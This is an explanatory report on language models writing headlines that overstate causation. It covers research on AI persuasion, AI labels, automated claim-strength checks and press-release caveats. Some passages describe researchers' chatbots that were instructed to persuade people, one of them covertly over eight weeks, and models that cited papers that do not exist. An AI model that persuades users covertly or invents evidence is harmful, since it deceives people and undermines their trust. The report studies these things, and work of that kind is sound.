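Tweets are closer to headlines in length. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants judged whether tweets were true. Participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. The difference was statistically significant, but participants recognised most of the false tweets of both kinds.

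Longer texts can have a large effect compared with reading nothing. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, each 151 to 308 words long, and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. They asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. One claim was causal: that Western sanctions had led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

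| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with no article, which is the relevant comparison if the article would not otherwise exist. If a propagandist uses GPT-3 to replace a human writer, the relevant comparison is with the original propaganda, and agreement was 3.9 points lower with GPT-3's articles.

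The last row makes the model look more persuasive than it is. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best AI article on each topic by how many readers agreed with its claim, so its score partly reflects luck. They also compared the best of three AI articles with a single human one.

Neither comparison is between a causal headline and a carefully worded one, which many readers would also take as causal. Changing the verb could therefore have an effect far smaller than 19 points, even if the headline as a whole were as persuasive as a propaganda article.

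### Open and covert persuasion in conversation

The largest claims about AI persuasion come from studies of conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people discussed a British policy by text with an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

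The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers. The ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established.

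AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to messages of about 55 words, written at human speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). A headline has room for about one claim, so there is little reason to expect AI's lead over human persuaders to carry over to headlines.

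Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These findings are only correlational, but they give no reason to expect that readers will discount overstated claims on their own.

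In ordinary use, a chatbot has fewer chances to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

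The researchers treated one survey question as a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The gap was smaller but still large on the full set of questions, at 0.034 standard deviations for covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

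The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the weak result, because the estimated effect on people who did read a covert argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

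Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert mention could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a covert mention in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. The researchers warn against treating that figure as causal because those people used the chatbot differently from the others.

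### Why a headline's effect could be larger or smaller

| Text | Length | Can respond to the reader | Aim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Daily coffee reduces the risk of depression" | 7 words | No | Report a study | A careful headline |
| Covert argument (Velez and colleagues) | Median of 54 words in a conversation | Yes | Change an opinion unnoticed | An ordinary chatbot |
| Open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Median of 212 words about basic income | Yes | Change an opinion | No persuasion |
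| AI in conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 294 words in an average message | Yes | Change an opinion | A chat about a neutral topic |

A person who doubts that coffee prevents depression can ask a chatbot whether cheerful people just drink more coffee, and a persuasive chatbot will answer. A headline that makes the same claim can't answer the question, so the doubt remains. On the other hand, readers can't ask a headline for its evidence.

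Intent also matters. Velez and Hackenburg both instructed their models to change people's minds, while causal headlines written by models usually result from poor summarising. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in the UK researched political topics with ordinary chatbots or a search engine. The results suggest that switching to chatbots may not increase belief in political misinformation.

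People also gave the open conversations their full attention, which they rarely give a headline in a feed. Hackenburg's conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had agreed to take part. When Velez's team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert argument on basic income.

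The 21 points and the 1 point don't give a useful range for a headline's effect. The 21 points is probably far too high, for the reasons above and because the comparison was with no persuasion at all. The effect could be smaller than 1 point, since changing a single verb could easily do less than eight weeks of argument. It could also be larger, because everyone who reads a headline sees its claim, whereas many of Velez's participants never saw the covert argument. Beliefs about an unfamiliar chemical may also be easier to shift than opinions about government payments.

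### Labels that name AI as the author

Publishers could label headlines as AI-generated to try to make readers more careful. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline "false". The researchers attribute it to people assuming that AI had written the headline with no human supervision.

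The label seems to matter less for other texts. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about policies such as geoengineering and drug imports, and the label didn't make them less persuasive. The psychology news site PsyPost points out that these messages were deliberately factual and logical, which may have made readers less likely to doubt them. In the history experiment, telling readers that AI had written the summary made no significant difference to how much they remembered. Perhaps people judge an argument by its contents but rely on the source when they have only a headline.

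Even where an AI label makes readers more doubtful, it doesn't show them which headlines overstate causation. Suppose a model writes 100 headlines, 30 of them overstated, and a publisher labels them all. Readers become more doubtful of all 100, including the 70 sound ones. Someone who trusts "Daily coffee is associated with lower rates of depression" a little less because AI wrote it has become less accurate, since that headline is correct.

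The label also doesn't flag human errors, and labeling some headlines as AI-written could make the ones people wrote look safer. Isch's experiment doesn't test this, because its "AI" label was on feedback about an abstract rather than the abstract itself. To judge whether "reduces" is justified, a reader needs to know what kind of study it was, and knowing who or what wrote the headline doesn't help with that.

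### Scale and repetition

There is evidence that AI increases the amount of misleading text. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. It mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when its operators began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change, on a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time.

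More articles can reach more people, but they may not keep strengthening each reader's belief. Goldstein's team suggests that its results may be a lower bound, partly because participants read only one article on each topic, while propagandists could show people many. Karell told Dolan that the small effects of history summaries might similarly add up over many uses of a chatbot, but that further research would have to test this.

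Velez's experiment did follow people over time and found no build-up. In seven surveys during the eight weeks, the covert group's answers to one question about basic income never differed significantly from the other participants' answers, and there was no clear upward trend. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. With so few conversations per person, though, the experiment could have missed a slow accumulation, and it is weak evidence about someone who reads health news every day.

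For effects to build up, repetition also has to change beliefs faster than those changes fade. When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About 14% of it remained after a typical gap of ten months. If the effect faded at a constant rate, it shrank by about 18% each month.

At that rate, the effect on a reader who sees one causal coffee headline a month would level off at between five and six times the effect of a single headline. With one a week, it would level off at about 22 times. Both figures assume that every headline has the same effect as the first and that the effect fades as slowly as that of a 14-minute conversation. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because a reader who already believes that coffee helps can't be persuaded much further, and the effect of a glance at a headline probably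 fades faster.

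## How automated checks of claim strength work and where they fail

Corrections miss many of the people who saw a headline, so it would be better to catch overstated headlines before publication. A claim-strength check is software that tries to do this by comparing the strength of a headline's causal claim with what its source supports. Yu's team ran one on thousands of press releases to estimate how often their claims were overstated, and a publisher could run one on every headline a language model writes.

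Current software is fairly good at grading how strong a causal claim a headline's verb makes, but less reliable at working out what the source supports. When few headlines are overstated, even a good check gives mostly false alarms.

### A check, step by step

Suppose a model writes "Daily coffee reduces the risk of depression" for the invented survey of 10,000 adults. A check would go through these steps:

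1. Find the cause and the effect in the headline, which are daily coffee and a lower risk of depression.
2. Grade the claim. A common scale runs from 0 (no relationship) through 1 (correlation) and 2 ("may" or "might" plus a causal verb) to 3 (a plain causal claim). This headline gets a 3.
3. Find the matching result in the source, and how the researchers obtained it.
4. Decide the highest grade that this evidence supports. A single snapshot supports only a 1.
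5. Compare the two grades, then flag the headline for an editor or rewrite it.

If H is the headline's grade and E is the highest grade the evidence supports, the rule is:

**Flag the headline if H > E.**

Here H is 3 and E is 1, so the check flags it. The same rule gives different answers for other wordings and other studies:

| Headline | Source | H | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Daily coffee reduces the risk of depression" | Survey | 3 | 1 | Flag |
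| "Daily coffee may reduce the risk of depression" | Survey | 2 | 1 | Flag |
| "Daily coffee is associated with lower rates of depression" | Survey | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| "Daily coffee reduces the risk of depression" | Large randomised trial | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| "Daily coffee is associated with lower rates of depression" | Large randomised trial | 1 | 3 | Pass, though it undersells the trial |

Most readers take "may reduce" and "is associated with" to mean about the same thing. A publisher that cares only about differences readers notice could therefore merge grades 1 and 2, which would let the second headline pass.

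Checking claim strength differs from fact-checking. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that a true-or-false verdict misses the subtle changes common in science journalism, and proposes finding two texts that discuss the same information and measuring how it changed between them. If coffee does prevent depression, a fact-checker would eventually pass the first headline, even though it overstates the survey.

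### Grading the wording

The simplest way to grade a headline is to look for words on a list. *Watch your language* counted such words in the titles and abstracts of 200 veterinary studies, leaving out the stated aims. "Association" or "associated" appeared in 133, and "increases" or "decreases", which the researchers classed as causal, appeared in 50. But this method ignores context. "Depression decreases as coffee drinking rises" contains a word classed as causal but describes only a correlation.

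Yu's group instead trained software on sentences that people had graded. For a 2019 study, the group labelled 3,061 conclusion sentences from the abstracts of observational health studies. It later added 2,076 statements from the titles and opening sentences of press releases, where most releases put their main finding. The group trained a version of BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on the 3,061 sentences to grade research conclusions.

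Software that grades sentences must then combine those grades into one for the whole conclusion. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* classed a conclusion as causal if it had at least one causal sentence, and 70.2% of the conclusions had two or more sentences. Under this rule, the software is more likely to misclassify a non-causal conclusion that has more sentences. If it wrongly called a hypothetical 5% of non-causal sentences causal, and its errors were independent, it would misclassify about 10% of non-causal conclusions with two sentences and 14% of those with three.

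Software also works best on text similar to its training data. *Capturing causal claims* reports that several language models were significantly better at finding causal sentences in social science papers after training on sentences from that field than after training only on general text. The researchers had only 1,058 labelled sentences from the field for training and testing combined. *PubMedCausal* (2026), a newer collection of labelled biomedical text, notes that its abstracts aren't typical because the researchers found them by searching for the word "causality". Headlines differ even more from medical abstracts. For example, "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", from Carro and colleagues, makes a causal claim with "blows up", a verb epidemiologists rarely use.

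Even people are sometimes unsure of the correct grade. In *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, reviewers rated the causal implication of 13.8% of abstracts as none, 34.2% as weak, 33.2% as moderate and 18.7% as strong. A yes-or-no check has to set its cutoff somewhere in the middle of this scale, where two thirds of the abstracts were rated weak or moderate.

Part of any automated check's error rate will come from disagreement over which phrases are causal. *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (2023) describes an early test in which GPT-4 classified a sentence saying that authoritative parenting "may be protective against" later obesity, although findings were mixed. GPT-4 identified the phrase and the uncertainty but chose "correlation", while the people who labelled the data had chosen "conditional causation".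 That counts as an error, but *Watch your language* lists the similar phrase "protective factor" as non-causal.

### Comparing a press release with its abstract

Yu's team graded papers and press releases separately and compared the grades, but didn't test the comparison on pairs that experts had labelled. Wright and Augenstein (2021) built such a test in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*. They took the expert grades from the two British studies of press releases and matched 663 releases to the abstracts of the papers they described. The release made a stronger claim than the abstract in 144 pairs, a weaker one in 113 and an equally strong one in 406.

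The researchers had few labelled pairs to train on, so they turned the task into filling in a blank, which language models of that period had already been trained to do on huge amounts of text. For the coffee headline, the input would look something like this: "Scientists claim coffee is associated with less depression. Reporters claim coffee reduces depression. The reporters' claims are ____." If words such as "mistaken" or "wrong" fit the blank best, the release exaggerates the finding. "Preliminary" means that the release plays the finding down, and "following" means that the two claims match. The researchers then used the trained models to label thousands of further pairs from the website ScienceDaily, and trained a final model on those labels.

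Wright and Augenstein compared this direct approach with one that also fills in a blank, but grades each sentence separately and then subtracts one grade from the other. They also tried training on both tasks together. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three answers and then averages the three results. A perfect score is 100.

| Training method | Direct comparison, 100 pairs | Separate grades, 200 sentences | Separate grades, 4,500 sentences |
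|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 |
| Fill in the blank | 39.1 | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| Fill in the blank, both tasks | 47.4 | 57.4 | 61.1 |

A program that always answered "same" would be right for 61% of the pairs but score only about 25, and the worst result in the table is barely better than that. Grading the sentences separately worked best. It also tolerates more error, because the check needs only the direction of the difference between the grades. If the abstract's true grade is 1 and the release's is 3, grades of 0 and 2 still give the right answer.

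The programs did best when the abstract described a correlation and the press release either did the same or exaggerated it. They struggled most to tell a hedged causal claim from a plain one. They should therefore be fairly good at catching a change from "linked to" to "reduces", but poor at catching a change from "may reduce" to "reduces", which readers do notice.

Some of that trouble may come from differences in labeling. Yu's group put "can" plus a causal verb in the top grade, while Wright and Augenstein appear to have grouped it with "might". If so, a program trained on the first set of labels would be marked wrong on the test for putting "can reduce" in the top grade.

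The programs behind these scores used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, so a score of 61 is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could do. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the programs were given the two sentences to compare, while a working check has to find them. Wright and Augenstein warned that results could be worse for press releases that simplify the science more heavily, and advised caution in using such models in practice.

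### Language models as judges

A publisher today would more likely give a large language model the scale and ask for a grade. Okumura did roughly this to score business advice, and told the model to output a single digit with no explanation. That keeps scoring simple, but an editor who disagreed with a grade would have no reasoning to examine.

Isch's team used GPT-4o's labels to train BERT, a small model that then coded all 194,631 articles. Silicon Canals reports, without giving figures, that GPT-4o had high precision and lower recall when compared with expert coders. When it called an abstract causal, the experts usually agreed, but it missed some that they had called causal. That balance suits a claim that overstatement is common. A publisher might prefer fewer misses, even with more false alarms, because editors can dismiss false alarms but won't see the claims that the check missed.

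The validation covers only the part of the check that classifies wording. Isch's team had tried to collect only cross-sectional studies, so it could treat every causal claim as too strong without looking up E for each paper. But 32% of its prestigious-journal sample was not strictly cross-sectional, and for those papers the verdict could have been wrong even if the check classified the verb correctly.

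Newer models still have trouble pinpointing the text they are reacting to. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on 50 news articles. Two trained annotators had marked passages that could exploit any of nine biases in readers, and a third person settled their disagreements. The bias closest to causal overstatement is "illusory correlation", in which a text links two events on insufficient grounds. In the codebook's example, crime rises by 5% the day after a mayor takes office, and the writer blames the mayor's policies.

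| Task | Models, no examples | Models, ten example articles | One annotator against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the biases in an article (F1) | 0.45–0.62 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Find the passages responsible (F1) | 0.06–0.15 | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

With ten examples, the models came close to human agreement on which biases an article contained, but reached less than half the human level of agreement on which passages contained them. For illusory correlation, the average score for finding the passages was 0.18, a rough figure because only 16 of the articles contained that bias. The models also had only one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full codebook.

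On average, the models flagged "authority bias", where a credential takes the place of evidence, in 30 articles, although it was present in only 19. Many of the passages they wrongly flagged mentioned an expert, a study or an institution. Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models responded to this surface cue instead of checking whether the credential had replaced evidence. Illusory correlation wasn't among the three biases that showed this most clearly, but a claim-strength check could fail in the same way. A model that reacts to the word "reduces" would flag headlines about good trials along with headlines about surveys.

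A headline's wording can also affect the model judging it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and had four Chinese models rate them on five-point scales. Compared with a neutral headline about the same event, emotional wording with an approximate number raised the models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. The ratings should not have changed, since only the wording did.

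The models also rated headlines with a negative verb as more misleading than neutral ones, by 0.33 to 1.06 points. Zhou and Zhang count this as a framing effect too, but the higher ratings may be partly correct, since some of those headlines probably were more misleading. Twenty human raters also rated the negative headlines as more misleading.

When the models were also given the article, the shift in severity shrank by 54% to 80% but didn't disappear. Zhou and Zhang didn't test causal verbs, and their analysis didn't account for repeated ratings of the same event, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, a publisher could easily have the model grade the study before showing it the headline, so that "Coffee reduces the risk of depression" can't make the survey look stronger than it is.

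### Working out what the source supports

As a shortcut at step 4, many checks, including Wright and Augenstein's and Yu's, use the grade of the source's own claim as E. This fails when the source overstates its findings. If the abstract of the coffee survey concludes that "daily coffee reduces depression", then H and E are both 3 and the headline passes. This would happen often in cross-sectional social science, where about 60% of the papers in Isch's 2024 sample had causal language in the title or abstract.

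Having software read the whole paper doesn't solve this, because it will usually find a sentence that supports a causal headline, whatever the study's design. In Isch's sample of 100 articles, all 25 with an unhedged causal claim in the title or abstract repeated it somewhere in the text. In a set of 69,580 articles, 81.8% had at least one causal passage in the full text.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a similar finding from a distant field, research on the inner workings of AI models. It graded 185 claims and the method behind each one, then took the difference between the two grades. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest more than the method supported, and the rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%).

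So a check has to set E from the method. A simple table in which randomised trials support a 3 and observational studies support a 1 would also make mistakes. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, point out that observational studies are crucial evidence when a trial would be impractical or unethical. Researchers cannot assign teenagers to smoke for 30 years, for example. A check that looked only at the latest survey of smokers would flag "Smoking causes lung cancer", even though decades of other research support the claim.

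Some observational designs can support a causal claim by themselves. Suppose an employer gives free coffee only to staff who earn less than £30,000. Staff who earn slightly less should be similar to those who earn slightly more, apart from the coffee. If depression is clearly lower just below the threshold, coffee is a good explanation, provided that nothing else changes at £30,000. Researchers call this design a regression discontinuity, and Isch's team deliberately left such studies out of its count.

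The phrase "provided that nothing else changes" is an assumption, and a check would have to judge whether it is reasonable. It might not be, for example if the same staff also get a housing allowance. Arif (2026), in *Seven myths about causal inference in ecology*, argues that debates about causal claims should focus less on labels and techniques and more on whether the assumptions are credible and clearly stated. Software can recognise the words "regression discontinuity" much more easily than it can find out about the housing allowance.

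A check can also go wrong by relying on the label "randomised trial". If researchers randomly assign people to drink coffee, the trial is good evidence about coffee's effects. They might also report that participants who slept longer had less depression, but they didn't assign how long people slept, so that finding is only a correlation. A check that gives the whole paper a 3 would pass "Longer sleep prevents depression".

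Scientists and journalists can also imply a cause without using a causal word. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* argues that a causal conclusion is implicit whenever the main message encourages people to act on a finding. "Want to avoid depression? Coffee drinkers have less of it" would get a 1 for its wording, even though it advises people to drink coffee. Rohrer (2026), in The 100% CI's *There is no such thing as “the association”*, complains that papers about "the association" between two things often make thinly veiled causal claims. A check based on verbs would miss many of these claims.

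### Asking a model to find the evidence

If the publisher has no source to hand, it could ask a model whether research supports the causal claim. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The test used 17 claims of the form "diabetes causes renal disease", of which clinicians had judged 11 supported and six unsupported.

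The models' precision was between 0.69 and 0.79. Answering "yes" to every claim would have given a precision of 0.65, because 11 of the 17 claims were supported. Most of the models accepted all 11, but five of the eight rejected only one of the six unsupported claims, and the best rejected half of them. In a claim-strength check, each wrongly accepted claim is an overstatement that the check misses. With only six unsupported claims, the rejection rates are very imprecise.

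The models also had to name papers as evidence, and many of the papers didn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48. None of the 46 papers named by Mistral's model were real.

Newer tools seem to have largely stopped inventing evidence, at least when they are given the articles. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three tools on 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Every quotation from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude was genuine. The tools also had to separate the 18 articles that discussed the pattern in depth from the 84 that mentioned it in passing. They found all 18, but they also counted so many passing mentions as substantial that their precision was only 0.21 to 0.35. A check built on such a tool could quote a real sentence about coffee and depression but misjudge how much it proves.

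### How many flags are correct

Suppose a publisher runs a check on 1,000 headlines, of which 300 are overstated. The check has a recall of 80%, so it catches 240 of the overstated headlines and misses 60. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, so it flags 70 of the 700 sound headlines. Of the 310 flags, 240 are correct, which is a precision of 77%.

Now suppose that the publisher switches to a model that overstates only 50 headlines in 1,000, and keeps the same check.

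| | 300 overstated | 50 overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated headlines flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Overstated headlines missed | 60 | 10 |
| Sound headlines flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Total flags | 310 | 135 |
| Precision | 77% | 30% |

The check is no worse than before, but seven in ten of its flags are now wrong. If p is the share of headlines that are overstated, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

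**precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)**

As p falls, sound headlines increasingly outnumber overstated ones, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. For 77% of flags to be correct again with 50 overstated headlines, the publisher would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%.

Both situations are realistic. The models that Carro and colleagues tested as journalists wrote causal headlines for 17.5% to 35.4% of absurd correlations, and a prompt that asked for caution lowered the average in Isch's summaries to 5.0%. A publisher that improves its prompt will therefore find its check less useful, and its editors may start to ignore the flags. For the same reason, a precision figure from one set of texts can't simply be applied to another. Half of the sentences used in *Capturing causal claims* were causal, a much higher share than most news feeds would have.

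The same arithmetic affects estimates of how common overstatement is. In the first column, the check flags 310 headlines when 300 are overstated, so the total is almost right even though 130 individual verdicts are wrong. Software can therefore give a good estimate for a large collection of papers even when it is unreliable for individual papers. In the second column, the check flags 135 headlines when only 50 are overstated, so a researcher who used the raw count would report nearly three times as many overstated headlines as there are.

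Low rates of causal language need the most careful interpretation because false alarms can account for much of what the software reports. Isch's software found causal language in 12.9% of articles in the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*, which explicitly disallows causal claims. Software that wrongly flagged 10% of non-causal articles would report about the same rate for a journal with almost no causal language. GPT-4o's high precision suggests that the actual false-alarm rate was lower, but someone would have to read the flagged articles to be sure.

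The effect of these errors also depends on what the publisher does with the flags. If an editor reviews them, the editor can dismiss the 70 false alarms in the first example but has to read 310 headlines to do so. If the software rewrites every flagged headline automatically, nobody has to read them, but it weakens the wording of 70 accurate headlines, perhaps including one about a large vaccine trial. Neither approach corrects the 60 headlines the check missed, and editors who trust the check may read those less carefully than they would have without it.

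Isch and colleagues' Computational Social Science Lab says it is creating simple tools to improve science communication and building a public dashboard for detecting overstated research. Accuracy on a benchmark wouldn't show how much such a tool helps a newsroom. To measure that, an editor could run the check on a random half of stories, then have people who don't know which stories were checked grade the published headlines against the studies. The graders would need to count headlines that understate trials as well as those that overstate surveys, because otherwise a check that changed every "reduces" to "linked to" would get a perfect score.

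## What rewriting, caveats and reader training achieve

Flagging an overstated headline does not help readers by itself. An editor or a model can reword the headline, a publisher can add a caveat to the story below it, or someone can teach readers to be more careful. Researchers have tested all three approaches. The most realistic test took place in working press offices, but people wrote the text, so it is only indirect evidence about headlines written by a model.

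### A trial in nine press offices

Adams and colleagues worked with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent them health-related press releases just before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups:

- For 64 releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence. Observational studies got cautious wording such as "may increase" or "is associated with", and experiments got "increases" or "can increase".
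- For 79, they suggested a statement about what the study design could show, for example that an observational study can't establish that wine caused the extra cancers.
- For 80, they suggested both.
- For the other 89, they suggested only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Each press office could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The researchers collected 2,257 news stories based on the releases, and two researchers graded each story without knowing which group its release was in. They counted a news headline as aligned if it followed the same rule, so a headline that made too weak a claim about a good experiment was not aligned either.

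They analysed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares releases by whether the researchers planned to offer a suggestion, regardless of whether the press office used it. The offers were assigned at random, so a difference in the news can be attributed to the offer. An as-treated analysis compares releases by their final wording, regardless of who suggested it. Journalists saw this wording, but these groups were not assigned at random. A press office that writes cautiously may also work with more cautious scientists or promote different kinds of research, and either could affect the news.

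| Outcome in the news | Suggestion offered | No suggestion offered | Release had the wording | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline aligned with the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim aligned with the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Story stated whether the study could show cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

The four-point rise for headlines was the only statistically significant result in the intention-to-treat analysis. It came entirely from the group offered both suggestions, where 62% of news headlines were aligned. In the group offered only the new wording, 49% were aligned, slightly below the 52% for the trivial change. Cautious wording may work better when a caveat accompanies it, but the as-treated results show no such pattern, so chance may have played a part.

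The as-treated differences are much larger. For observational studies alone, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. Journalists do read press releases, so some of this difference is probably causal, but it is hard to tell how much.

### Why a good suggestion changes so little

The two alignment groups contained 144 press releases. In 55 of them the claims already matched the evidence, and another 30 made no causal claim. Adams and colleagues suggested new wording for the remaining 59, and press offices adopted it in 35. Headlines were harder to change, and the offices adopted only nine of the 22 new ones the researchers suggested.

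So a trial of better headlines changed nine headlines out of 144. By the researchers' estimates, 76% of headlines in the final releases were aligned where they had offered suggestions, and 70% where they hadn't. The effect on the news then follows roughly from a simple product:

**effect of offering a suggestion ≈ share of texts it changes × effect of changing a text**

Even if the whole as-treated gap of 28 points were causal, a six-point difference between the releases would raise the share of aligned news headlines by less than two points. The small result is therefore weak evidence about whether aligned wording works once a writer uses it.

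A newsroom could run into the same problem with software. In the earlier example of 1,000 headlines, a check caught 240 of the 300 that were overstated. If editors accepted its suggestions as often as press officers accepted new headlines (41%), they would fix about 98, and about 202 overstated headlines would still be published. Making the cautious wording the default would avoid this, but busy editors would then also keep unnecessary changes to headlines that weren't overstated.

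The low number of suggestions was also partly good news, because many writers were evidently willing to be cautious without help. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of these offices' releases about observational studies contained a caveat about causation. In the trial, more than 30% of the drafts had one before any suggestions were made. Taking part may have made press officers more careful, or the offices that volunteered may already have been changing.

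### Whether caution costs coverage

Press officers might resist caveats because they expect journalists to ignore a cautious story. The trial's results give them little reason to worry about wording. Of the releases, 55% made the news whether or not press officers received suggestions for aligning claims with the evidence. When releases were compared by the wording they actually used, the shares were within two points of each other.

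The two analyses disagree about caveats and other statements about study design. Releases that contained such a statement made the news 66% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. When releases were randomly assigned to get a suggestion to add one, 53% of those with the suggestion made the news, compared with 56% of those without it, a difference that wasn't significant. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* found the same kind of disagreement in headline experiments. Caveats probably reduce coverage little or not at all, and these results don't justify expecting them to increase it.

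Even when a press release contained a caveat about causation, four out of five news stories left it out. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, had already found that the odds of a caveat about a causal claim appearing in the news were 9.5 times as high when the release had one. Without one in the release, those odds were very low.

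### What readers take from a caveat

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, ran four sets of experiments on people who do see the caveat. In the first, 164 people read nine short science stories. Some stories ended by saying that the scientists wanted more research before generalising their results, some also gave a specific reason for caution, and others had no caveat. After each story, half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100, and the other half rated how interesting the story was.

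The general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Interest changed by less than half a point. In follow-up tests with new participants, caveats made the researchers seem more cautious and the stories no harder to understand. In a later experiment with complete press releases, the choice of topic changed interest by about 10 points and the caveat changed it by 0.2.

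Bott and colleagues also tested caveats that made no sense. In a story about testosterone and empathy, "one caveat" was that the hormone had increased activity in a part of the brain irrelevant to the conclusion. Readers still rated the researchers about six points less confident. The same sentence had no such effect when it began "In an exciting development", so readers were responding partly to the word "caveat" itself.

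Bott and colleagues take this as encouragement to include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. But it is also a reason to be careful about adding caveats automatically. If a publisher's software put "One limitation is…" under every story, readers would probably trust sound studies less, as well as weak ones.

In the final experiment, the researchers asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom which of 16 press releases deserved a news story. Here the caveats stated explicitly that the study couldn't show cause and effect. They made no detectable difference to the students' choices, and neither did changing "reduces" to "may reduce" or "linked to lower". When students explained their decisions about releases with caveats, 17 of their reasons concerned the caveat or the need for more research, and 306 concerned something else, such as novelty or audience size.

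None of these experiments shows that a caveat changes what readers believe about causes. Those on readers' impressions measured how confident the researchers seemed, and their caveats mostly dealt with causation indirectly. The newsroom experiment used relevant caveats but measured only judgments of newsworthiness. Isch's experiment measured belief, but the note on study design made no detectable difference to it.

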